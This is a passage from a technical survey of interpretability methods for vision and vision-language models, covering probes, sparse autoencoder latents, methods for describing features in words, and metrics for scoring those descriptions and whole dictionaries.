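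Surroundedness is the closest of these cues to "inside", but the probes only label patches as figure or ground, not how two objects are placed relative to each other. In photographs the main object is usually surrounded by background, so a direction that favours surrounded regions would be useful even if the model had no general concept of inside and outside.

### Number, distance and the few tests of latents

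Several recent studies have tested the concept of number. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model to count up to 49 black stones in pictures of Go boards, ignoring the white stones, and up to 99 characters in text. Its stone counts were always right up to 49 and always wrong from 50 on.

They then trained a probe to detect whether there was a black stone at a given position, applied it to all 361 positions on the board, and added up the answers. The total matched the true number up to 120, so the model's vision part registered every stone. But the researchers did the adding, so this result shows that the model represents stones, not their number. Another of their tests is better evidence that it represents number. When the model had to say whether an image and a text contained the same number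 of items, it was right more than 70% of the time for 50 to 99 stones, compared with 50% for guessing, although it could not name any of those numbers.

*NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested established vision-language models on 10,800 controlled images. Its probes could read the number of objects from early layers of the vision part. Differences between models arose mainly later, when the language part produced the answer.

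None of these results concerns a single SAE latent, and tests of latents on abstract relations are rare. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, the study of hazards on construction sites, includes one of the few. It uses 355 pairs of images that show the same excavator and worker, with the worker near the machine in one image and far from it in the other. In the model Qwen2.5-VL, a probe distinguished near from far with an AUC of 0.82. The best single latent at the same layer reached only 0.548 on held-out images, barely above chance. Single latents for the objects did much better, with AUCs of 0.857 for the worker and 0.826 for the excavator.

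The study concludes that the relation is spread over many parts of the activity. That is plausible, but the SAEs captured only about 80% to 84% of the activity's variance, so the relation could have been in the part they missed. The probe's score may also slightly overstate how well it detected distance. When asked, the model confirmed that there was a worker in 69% of near images and 55% of far ones, so the probe may have picked up how visible the worker was as well as the distance.

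No comparable test of SAE latents appears to exist for inside and outside, or for occlusion (one object partly hiding another). Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 latents for three families of depth cues, but they identified these latents by their contribution to predicting depth, not by searching for latents that respond to occlusion.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The main dispute is about how much a successful probe proves. Critics point out that a probe can read a concept even when no single feature represents it. In an early example, OpenAI found no neuron for San Francisco in CLIP, and no clear combination of neurons such as "California" and "city", although CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken there. Critics also argue that the model may never use the information the probe reads.

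In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) ran a hand-made test on a vision transformer they had trained to count up to ten black shapes. They took an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B, then copied the activity of shape A's token from the first image into the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though shape A looks the same in both images. The token for A therefore already carried some information about the total.

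The probe results were almost the opposite of the copying results. Probes read the count poorly from the tokens of single objects in the middle layers, but with more than 90% accuracy in the final layers, where copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the class token from the middle layers on, yet copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the count has already reached the class token by the final layers, so later changes to the other tokens have little effect.

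This is strong evidence that a model can hold readable information that it doesn't use. The evidence is weaker for the reverse claim, that the middle layers use information that can't be read well, because the probes were linear and took one token at a time as input. A different probe might have read more. The copied information was also imprecise. With three shapes in the first image and one in the second, copying never raised the answer above 2.

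Defenders of such tests respond to critics by pointing to interventions and to results that transfer to new kinds of image. In the figure-ground study, probes on early layers did fairly well on photographs but fell to about chance on the controlled images, while probes on middle layers still did well on several of them. This makes a shallow explanation of the middle-layer results much less likely. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, and by the study's own account, its method can't show how figure and ground affect anything else the model does.

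Interventions test directly whether a model uses a representation, but some provide stronger evidence than others. When Pang and colleagues masked between one and five tokens that their probe had identified as black stones, the model's answer fell by exactly that number. This confirms that the model counts those stones, but removing a stone should lower the count however the model represents number. The layer-5 experiment of Lepori and colleagues is more convincing because it changed the relation without changing the objects. It also supports the critics. In later layers, the probe could still detect sameness almost perfectly, but adding the same kind of direction no longer reliably changed the model's answer. A researcher who chose a late layer because the probe did well there would have picked a direction with little influence on the answer.

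A model can also give a relation too little weight. In the construction study, Qwen2.5-VL gave a higher hazard score to the near image in 79% of pairs, so distance affected its decisions. But it still called 74% of the far scenes hazardous, mostly because a worker and an excavator were both present. Its scores separated near from far scenes with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.82 for the probe. When the researcher made the decision depend on the probe's reading as well, the model correctly called 58% of far scenes safe, up from 36%, without missing any more near scenes.

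## Describing a feature in words and scoring the description

A hand-made test checks a concept that somebody has already thought of. With thousands of latents in a dictionary, researchers usually want to start from the latents instead and get a short written description of each one, which they can search and compare. Each description is an interpretation of a latent, and researchers can score it by testing its prediction that the latent is active on images that fit the description and inactive on the rest.

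### From a grid to a sentence

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) reports an early large-scale attempt to collect descriptions. Online workers looked at the 15 images that most activated a unit, with the active regions marked, and wrote what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, for a total of 60,000 descriptions.

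The researchers then trained a model called MILAN on these descriptions so that it could describe new units. A model that simply picks the most probable description tends to be vague, because "animals" fits a great many grids. MILAN therefore picks the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2\,\log p(d)$$

where $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would write $d$ for the image regions $E$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would write it for any unit at all. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 20% for these regions and 10% in general, while "grass near animals" has 5% and 0.001%. The scores are −1.15 and −0.69, so the more specific description wins although people are four times less likely to write it.

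MILAN made some odd mistakes on unfamiliar material. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. It sometimes described the surroundings of the marked regions instead of the regions themselves. *CoSy* (2024) also notes that MILAN depends on its collection of human descriptions and so works less well for tasks beyond it.

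General-purpose vision-language models have largely removed the need for such a collection, since they can describe a grid without special training. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses one to describe SAE latents, which it displays with their five top images and a heat map on each. It then uses the descriptions to explain a classifier's answers. For one photograph that the classifier correctly labels "bridegroom", the largest contribution (+4.07) comes from a latent described as "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", and a latent described as a men's suit jacket with a necktie adds 1.62. These explanations depend on the descriptions being accurate. If the first latent actually responds to white fabric, its contribution is still 4.07, but the reason given for it is wrong.

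### Describing a feature by steering

A model that describes a grid can be misled by whatever else is in the pictures. If birds often sit on the branches that activate a latent, the description may be about birds. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tried a method that needs no grid. It uses both parts of a vision-language model, the vision encoder and the language model that reads its tokens, and has three steps:

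1. Give the model a plain white image.
2. At one layer of the vision encoder, add $\alpha d_i$ to every token, where $d_i$ is the latent's item in the dictionary and $\alpha$ sets the strength.
3. Tell the language model that the image highlights some visual element, and ask for a description of it in one sentence.

Ferrando and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the vision encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. For comparison, they also had each model describe a latent's top five images, either with the inactive patches hidden or with a heat map laid over each image. In a hybrid method, they showed the top five images while steering the encoder.

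The table below shows two of the several ways they scored the descriptions, with figures for a middle layer. For *overlap*, a separate model marks the region of a photograph that fits the description. The score is the area shared by this region and the latent's active patches, divided by the total area the two cover. For the *AUC*, an image generator makes pictures from the description, and the score is the chance that one of these pictures activates the latent more than a random photograph does.

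| Method | Gemma 3, overlap | Gemma 3, AUC | InternVL3, overlap | InternVL3, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a blank image | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top five, inactive patches hidden | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Top five, heat maps | 0.198 | 0.791 | 0.201 | 0.775 |
| Hybrid, inactive patches hidden | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |
| Hybrid, heat maps | 0.203 | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.833 |

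Steering alone does about as well as the top images on overlap and clearly worse on AUC. The hybrid does best on both, with an exception in a later layer of Gemma 3, where steering alone had the highest overlap (0.204, compared with 0.196 for the better version of the hybrid). This contradicts the paper's claim that the hybrid does best across all layers and measures.

The overlap scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. When Ferrando and colleagues steered with random directions of the same length, the resulting descriptions still scored 0.149, compared with 0.204 for real latents in the same test. Regions that suit one description often suit another, perhaps because so many photographs have one main object. The AUC separates random directions from real latents much better, at 0.439 and 0.691 respectively.

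To study descriptions that name the bird instead of the branches, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 latents on which steering and top images differed most in overlap. Many of these had a steered description about background. For one latent, steering gave a description of thin, intertwining branches with dark berries, while the top images gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". For both models, top images with heat maps led to descriptions of animals for 125 of the 300 latents where steering had given background. The hybrid did so for 116 or 117. Hiding the inactive patches reduced the count far more, to 23 for Gemma 3, without any steering. These are not typical rates, because the 300 latents were the most extreme cases. The count for steering is zero only because its descriptions were the standard of comparison.

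Steering can also produce false descriptions, because the language model is told that something is highlighted and may invent something to fit. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the blank image to Gemma 3 without steering, the two smaller versions correctly described a white space, but the largest described a stylised bird in flight. The largest version also gave the best descriptions when the encoder was steered. An unsteered blank image is an easy control, and any steered description that resembles the one it produces is suspect.

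The two methods also describe different things. A grid shows which images activate a latent, whereas steering shows how the language model describes the latent's direction when it is added. Ferrando and colleagues correctly call steering causal, but it shows an effect on the language model's words, not what causes the latent to activate. For the "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2, which are active around an object and depend on it, the two descriptions could well differ and both be correct. Agreement between the methods is still useful evidence, because descriptions from top images tended to score better on generated pictures the more closely they resembled the steered ones.

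### Network Dissection

Free-text descriptions are hard to score because someone has to decide which images fit them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, avoided this by choosing descriptions from a fixed list of concepts that people had already marked in photographs. They combined several collections into a dataset called Broden, with labels for hundreds of objects, parts and scenes as well as materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg can count as "cat", "leg" and "black".

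For each unit, a program finds the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the photograph and keeps the region above the threshold. If $M(x)$ is this region in image $x$ and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

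The bars stand for the number of pixels. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU and counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

This is a lenient requirement. If the unit's regions and the concept's regions each cover 10,000 pixels in total, an overlap of 770 pixels is enough. But high scores are impossible for common concepts, because the fixed threshold limits the unit's regions to about 0.5% of the pixels. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. Even if the unit's regions fell entirely on the right colour, the IoU would be only about 0.005/0.09 = 0.055. The IoU for a colour therefore can't be compared with the IoU for a small object. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, but not the order of the networks they compared.

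Human raters checked the automatic names for units in a network trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, they looked at 15 top images and said whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The check covered only units that raters had found interpretable, and compared the automatic names with descriptions written by people.

| Layer | Human description accepted | Network Dissection accepted |
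|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

The gap is widest in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures didn't cover much of what the units responded to. A unit that detects something outside Broden's list gets a low score or the wrong name, even if a person can easily tell what it detects. Free-text descriptions help. On four networks that MILAN had not been trained on, its descriptions agreed better with human ones than Network Dissection's names did, with similarities of 0.31 to 0.38 compared with 0.21 to 0.25.

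Bau and colleagues also used the score to compare single units with random directions. They replaced the 256 units of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, at right angles to one another, so that the layer held the same information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

### Why rating top images measures only recall

The human raters who checked Network Dissection saw only top-activating images, a weakness shared by most studies of this kind. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) worked out what such ratings measure in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

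Let $A$ be the set of images on which the feature is highly active, and $C$ the set of images that fit the description. Treat the description as a prediction of the activation. An image in both sets is a true positive. An image in $A$ but not in $C$ is a false negative, because the feature was active and the description failed to predict it. An image in $C$ but not in $A$ is a false positive. The raters look at the images in $A$ and report what share of them fit the description:

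$$\frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives} + \text{false negatives}} = \text{recall}$$

False positives don't appear in this formula. They lower *precision*, $|A \cap C|/|C|$, the share of fitting images on which the feature is active.

(The two names swap if the feature is treated as a prediction of the concept, as Gale and colleagues did with their butterfly detector. What they call recall is precision here.)

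Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A feature for pets is active on the first three.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

"Pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, since both words fit all three active pictures, so recall doesn't penalize a description that is too broad. Precision doesn't penalize one that is too narrow, and "dog" and "cat" get the same perfect score as "pet". Only IoU, which here counts images instead of pixels, is highest for "pet" alone, the correct description.

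The butterfly unit shows how large the difference can be in a real network. If the unit's 60 strongest images count as highly active, the description "monarch butterfly" has a recall of 98%, but its precision and IoU are both below 5%. A stricter or looser cut-off would change these numbers.

### Two tests for a score

Dozens of studies score descriptions, and they use many different formulas. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all of them need only two lists of numbers, one with the feature's activation on each image and one that records whether the image fits the description. They call this framework NeuronEval. It let them compare 18 scores on the same data, by damaging a good description in two ways and checking whether the score falls:

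- **Missing-labels test.** Each image that fits the description loses its label with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a feature that responds to all cats.
- **Extra-labels test.** Random other images gain the label until about twice as many have it. This imitates a description that is too general, such as "animal" for a dog feature.

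To pass, a score must fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for more than 90% of units in both tests. It must do this both for real units from vision and language models and for simulated units that match their description perfectly. The table shows how often some of the scores fell for the real units.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were extra | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
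| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Correlation, half top and half random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |

Correlation measures how closely the two lists rise and fall together. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting each list's average. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against recall as the cut-off changes, and F1 combines precision and recall at one cut-off.

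The 0% for recall was predictable without an experiment, because adding labels can never reduce the number of active images that are labeled. Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 1,000 images in a million that fit its description, and the extra-labels test wrongly labels 1,000 more. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, and AUC from 1 to 0.9995, because both scores count the 998,000 images that are neither active nor labeled. F1 falls to 0.67, IoU to 0.5 and correlation to 0.71. SAE latents are designed to be active rarely, so the failing scores do worst on them.

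Rare concepts also explain the result when half the images are top-activating and half are random, a popular way to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. If the feature is active on one image in 1,000, the test adds a wrong label to about one in 1,000 of the others, so there is about a 2.5% chance that any of the 25 random images has a wrong label. When none does, the score usually can't change. In their simulation at this frequency, the score fell in 2.7% of trials. The problem is the small, unbalanced sample, since correlation passes the test when it uses all the images.

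The added labels are random, whereas a real description that is too general covers related things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with real categories from a hierarchy of word meanings, such as the next broader category for each ImageNet class. Some percentages changed a lot (the AUC detected extra labels for 52% of units, up from 17% with random labels), but the five scores that had passed the original tests passed again.

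A second comparison used units whose meaning is known, mostly in the final layer of classifiers, where each unit stands for one class. It measured how well each score ranks correct unit-description pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored highest (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867) and AUPRC (0.841). Recall scored 0.672, and correlation computed on half top-activating and half random images scored 0.661. This ranking is weaker evidence than the two tests because final-layer units may differ from the hidden units that people usually want to describe.

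Passing the tests is a minimum requirement for a score. Cosine similarity passes, but it depends on a feature's average activation, which doesn't matter in itself because the next layer can cancel it out. Oikarinen and colleagues report that adding 1 to every activation in a network trained on bird photographs lowered cosine similarity's result on known concepts from 0.90 to 0.04 and changed no other score. They recommend correlation instead.

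The framework also helps to interpret the comparison of steering with top images. The AUC there uses pictures generated from the description, which favours descriptions that are too specific. If a latent responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it strongly, so "black cat" will score well. The overlap score uses only the latent's five strongest photographs, so it can fail to penalise descriptions that are too general. Each score catches some errors that the other misses, so the hybrid's lead on both in the middle layers is more convincing than a lead on either alone.

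### The cost of looking beyond the top images

Ratings of top images remain common largely because they are cheap. Calculating a correlation requires people to judge every image in the pool. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $600 for one unit and one description, with three raters per image.

Raters also make mistakes. In a small trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", they were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, false reports of a rare concept far outnumber correct ones. If 50 of 50,000 images show lizards and a single rater judges them all, the rater will correctly report a lizard in about 44 images and falsely report one in about 6,500.

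Their solution is to show raters mainly the images that matter most to the correlation, those where the activation is unusual and an automatic model that takes little compute predicts that the concept is present. They then weight each rating by $p/q$, where $p$ is the chance of drawing the image in an ordinary random sample and $q$ is the chance of drawing it in this one. An image that is 20 times as likely to appear counts for one twentieth as much, so the estimate isn't biased towards top images. The usual mixture of top and random images lacks this correction. The method needs about one thirtieth as many images for the same accuracy.

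Combining the ratings differently gives a further saving of about five times. Oikarinen and colleagues calculate the probability that the concept is present from the ratings, the error rate and how likely the concept was before any ratings. Majority voting treats a report of a lizard the same whether lizards are common or rare. With a 13% error rate and a concept on 1% of images, two "yes" ratings out of three give a probability of only about 6%.

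Together, the two changes cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions of vision units came from Oikarinen and Weng's method, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It beat recent methods in which a language model writes a sentence from the top images. A sum can cover several meanings and the weaker activations, which a sentence about the top images tends to leave out.

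### Shortcuts in automated scoring

Models can also do the scoring. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* adapts a method from language model research, in which one model writes the description and another uses it to predict activations. A captioning model first describes each of an image's 16 cells. A language model reads the captions and activations for five top images and writes a description of the latent. It then takes the same test as the study's human participants, predicting the activations for five other top images and five random ones, but from the captions alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

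The study compared these scores with the participants' scores on the two latents they were given. Across 14 images the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62, but with so few images the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model scored higher than the average person on both latents, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Because half the images are top images and half are random, the score probably penalizes overly general descriptions too little. A description such as "plants" might score nearly as well as "bare branches" if few of the random images contain plants.

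*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports a different problem in automated scores for language models. In the main example, the scoring model reads a description and a short text with some words or word fragments marked, and answers whether the marked parts fit the description. Half of the score comes from cases where the latent was active on the marked parts, so the right answer is yes. The other half comes from cases where a program placed the marks and the latent was not active on them.

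That program put too many marks in the inactive texts, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the active ones. A rule that only counts marks, and uses the number in the inactive texts, was correct 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models given the descriptions were correct 83.8% of the time. Chen then tested a similar rule, fixed in advance, that did not use the number in the inactive texts. On 500 further latents, it was correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

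Other shortcuts came from how the texts were chosen. In one collection, a program had cut texts out around the latent's strongest activation, which therefore fell exactly in the middle of 91% of the texts where the latent was active. Predicting a high activation in the middle and zero elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. Another collection mixed top-activating and random texts. There, predicting each text's true average activation for every word gave a correlation of 0.29, while GPT-4 reached 0.16 using the descriptions. The averaging rule requires the true activations, so it can't be used in practice, but its result shows how much of a score can come from telling top texts from random ones.

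The scoring models did not necessarily use the shortcuts. When Chen rebuilt the texts so that both kinds had similar marks, the counting rule fell to chance, but the score of the one original scoring model that could be rerun hardly changed. The results show that a high score on such data is not in itself evidence of a good description, but they don't show that published rankings of features or dictionaries are wrong. Chen proposes that researchers report the description's score alongside the best score obtainable without it, and check that a description borrowed from another feature does no better than that baseline.

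All of this evidence comes from language models, and image scores would need their own checks. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so a rule that always predicts high activations in the central cells might score well. Top images for one latent also resemble one another, so a scoring model that is given all ten images together might pick out the five similar ones without any description.

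*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports a control in which the captions were shuffled among the cells. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so cell position alone can't explain the original score. But the control doesn't test whether the description matters, because the description stayed the same. Testing that would require keeping the captions in place and swapping in another latent's description.

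A latent might respond to the look of generated pictures whatever they show, which would inflate scores based on such pictures. The random directions that Ferrando and colleagues tested are a good control for this. Pictures generated from the descriptions of those directions activated the latents slightly less than random photographs did, so their artificial look was not what raised the AUC for real latents.

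## Scoring a whole set of features

Scores for written descriptions require a sentence for every latent, and they depend on the wording as well as the latent. To compare whole dictionaries, researchers also use scores that need no description. Some measure how closely the images that activate a latent resemble one another. Others compare latents with labels that people have already given to the images. Averaging the scores over all latents gives one number for the dictionary.

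### A grid turned into a number

Pach and colleagues introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS) in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Like someone looking at a grid, it checks whether a latent's images are alike, but it covers the whole pool and gives more weight to stronger activations:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

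Here $\tilde a_n$ is the latent's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest activation in the pool is 0 and the highest is 1. The similarity $s_{nm}$ compares the activation vectors that images $n$ and $m$ produce in a separate vision model, usually DINOv2. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 on images A, B and C, and 0 on the rest of the pool.

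| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| A and C | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 |
| B and C | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.812 |

The score is 0.812/1.16 = 0.70. The unweighted average of the three similarities is 0.47, so the weighting mostly discounts the odd image C.

MS can detect a second meaning that a grid would not show. The invented feature activates strongly on 8,000 dogs and moderately on 4,800 wheels, with average activations of 8 and 3 out of 10. If the similarity is 0.8 between two dogs or two wheels and 0.1 between a dog and a wheel, the score is about 0.59. Without the wheels it would be 0.8, although the grid would show only dogs in both cases. But MS, like a grid, leaves out dogs that don't activate the feature, because their weight is zero.

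To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues asked 71 people 1,000 questions about which of two image grids was more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with MS 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8, so small differences in MS mean little. The participants judged how alike the images were, which is also what MS measures. Unlike the Machine Interpretability Score, MS doesn't test whether the images help anyone predict the feature's response to a new image.

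In the last layer of CLIP, the best ordinary neuron scored 0.01. The best latent scored 0.82 in an SAE with as many latents as the layer has neurons, and 1.00 in one with 64 times as many. (These were Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries together, so that the first few latents have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves.)

The formula probably explains part of the gap between neurons and latents. A neuron usually takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, most images fall near the middle of its range. Nearly every pair of images then counts toward the score, which ends up close to the average similarity of two random images, about zero in DINOv2. A neuron could have nine images of parrots in its grid and still score close to zero. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most images, so only a few pairs count.

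The best score also tends to rise with the number of latents. A latent that activated on just two copies of one photograph would score 1.00. Across the whole dictionary, scores rose until the SAE was four times as wide as the layer and then fell, and at 64 times the layer's width they were lower than at equal width. Stricter sparsity also raised the scores, but it reduced the share of variance in CLIP's activity that the SAE accounted for, from 74.9% with 50 active latents per image to 31.3% with one.

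### A version without a second vision model

MS also depends on the model used to measure the similarity between images. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 (a vision-language model) and 0.52 in CLIP. A latent that activated on random images would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP, which would be a good score with DINOv3. When they scored the same SAEs with each model, the scores were always highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

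Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), compares images by the SAE's own latents. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above its average in the training data. For two images with sets of active latents $B_n$ and $B_m$, the similarity is

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

The TMS of a latent is the average of this fraction over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active. If two images have the active latents {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5}, they share three of five distinct latents, so their similarity is 0.6. The idea is that a latent for bird wings should often be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers, whereas a polysemantic latent would be active alongside a more varied set.

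TMS also has a baseline problem, because both images in a pair always share the latent under test. If each image has ten active latents and the pair shares no others, the similarity is 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents it is 1/127, or 0.008. This difference matters because the average TMS of one DINOv3 dictionary was 0.084. Filus and Pokuciński found higher scores for SAEs with fewer active latents, and the higher baseline may explain some of that effect.

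The two scores mostly agree when DINOv3 supplies the activity, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. For CLIP, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński also trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents with the most weight for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class dropped. With four latents removed, the drop had a correlation of 0.86 with average TMS across the CLIP SAEs, and 0.65 with MS. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, MS usually correlated more strongly with the drop. These correlations are hard to interpret because the SAEs differed in sparsity. When an image has only ten active latents, removing one takes away more of the classifier's evidence than when many are active, whatever the latent means.

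Both scores are also unsuitable for abstract features. A latent that perfectly detected sameness would activate on an image of two red shoes and on an image of two blue stars. Because these images look different and share few other latents, it would score badly on MS and TMS, while a latent for one breed of dog would score well.

### Sparse probing

If the pool has labels, researchers can use sparse probing to measure how well a few latents identify each class. They choose the latents, often just one or five, that best separate images of a class from the others, and train a simple classifier on them. *Beyond SAEs* does this on six labelled image datasets with dictionaries of 12,288 latents. The score is AUPRC, and random guessing would score about the fraction of images that belong to the class. The table shows four of the seven methods compared.

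| Dictionary | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five latents | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK SAE | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

ConSDL is the paper's own method. It has no encoder and instead searches for the best activations separately for each input. It is meant to learn the same dictionary when training starts from a different random point, and it largely succeeds. On CLIP, about 9,000 of its latents had close counterparts in other runs, compared with about 4,000 for the ReLU SAE. Yet the two have the same sparse-probing score with five latents, so sparse probing can fail to detect a large difference in reproducibility.

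It also ranks Matryoshka SAEs differently than MS does. Pach and colleagues found that these had the best MS overall, but here they score worse than the ReLU and TopK SAEs in every column. The two studies used different versions of CLIP and different settings, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a claim that one type of SAE is "more interpretable" may hold for only one score.

### Matching groups of latents to human labels

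Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison with human labels so far in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on CLIP and DINOv2, using one list of numbers per image. The images came from CUB (bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes) and COCO (everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object).

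Their simplest method treats a latent as a yes-or-no detector that says yes whenever its activation is above zero. For each attribute, it finds the latent with the highest F1, the score that combines precision and recall. But an SAE may split one attribute between several latents, each of which covers only some of the images. Klotz and colleagues therefore also build a group of latents for each attribute:

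1. Choose the latent that best matches the images with the attribute.
2. Set aside the images on which this latent is active.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining images with the attribute.
4. Stop when another latent would not improve the group's F1, or when the group has three latents.

The group counts as active if any of its latents is active. Since later latents can fill gaps, the first ones should above all avoid false alarms. The recommended version therefore chooses latents by

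$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R}$$

which gives precision $P$ more weight than recall $R$.

Suppose ten images show a striped belly. Latent X is active on nine of them and on seven other images. Latent Y is active on five of the ten and no other images. Latent Z is active on the remaining five and on one image without a striped belly. X is the best single latent by F1 (0.69). Y is the best by $F_{0.5}$ (0.83, compared with 0.61 for X), and adding Z to cover the remaining five images gives the pair an F1 of 0.95.

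More latents give more chances of a lucky match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an SAE of the same size with random weights. Groups scored higher than single latents for every type of SAE, but still well below a probe trained on the model's full activity, so the latents capture only part of what CLIP and DINOv2 represent about these attributes. Groups are easy to interpret if they are small. When the limit was 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five, but a few needed more than ten, and it is doubtful that an SAE has learned an attribute at all if matching it takes that many latents.

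The method ignores activation strength, so a latent that responds strongly to horses and faintly to dogs counts as a detector of both. This is deliberate, because Klotz and colleagues regard a latent that encodes different things at different strengths as poorly separated. A matching method that used the strengths generally did worse on their next test.

### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

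A latent can match an attribute because it responds to something that usually accompanies that attribute. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make minimal pairs from photographs. In synCUB, the model changes one attribute of a bird, for example a plain breast to a spotted one, and keeps its pose and the background. In synCOCO, it removes one kind of object from a scene. They didn't add objects, because a car in place of a table would look unrealistic.

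Edits of this kind often go wrong. An automatic classifier checked the synCOCO pairs, but people then rejected 36.1% of the pairs that passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible. Of 9,000 pairs, 2,534 remained after selection and checking. For synCUB, 2,933 of 3,063 pairs remained, but people reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged. In a later blind check, reviewers rejected about a tenth of the unflagged pairs.

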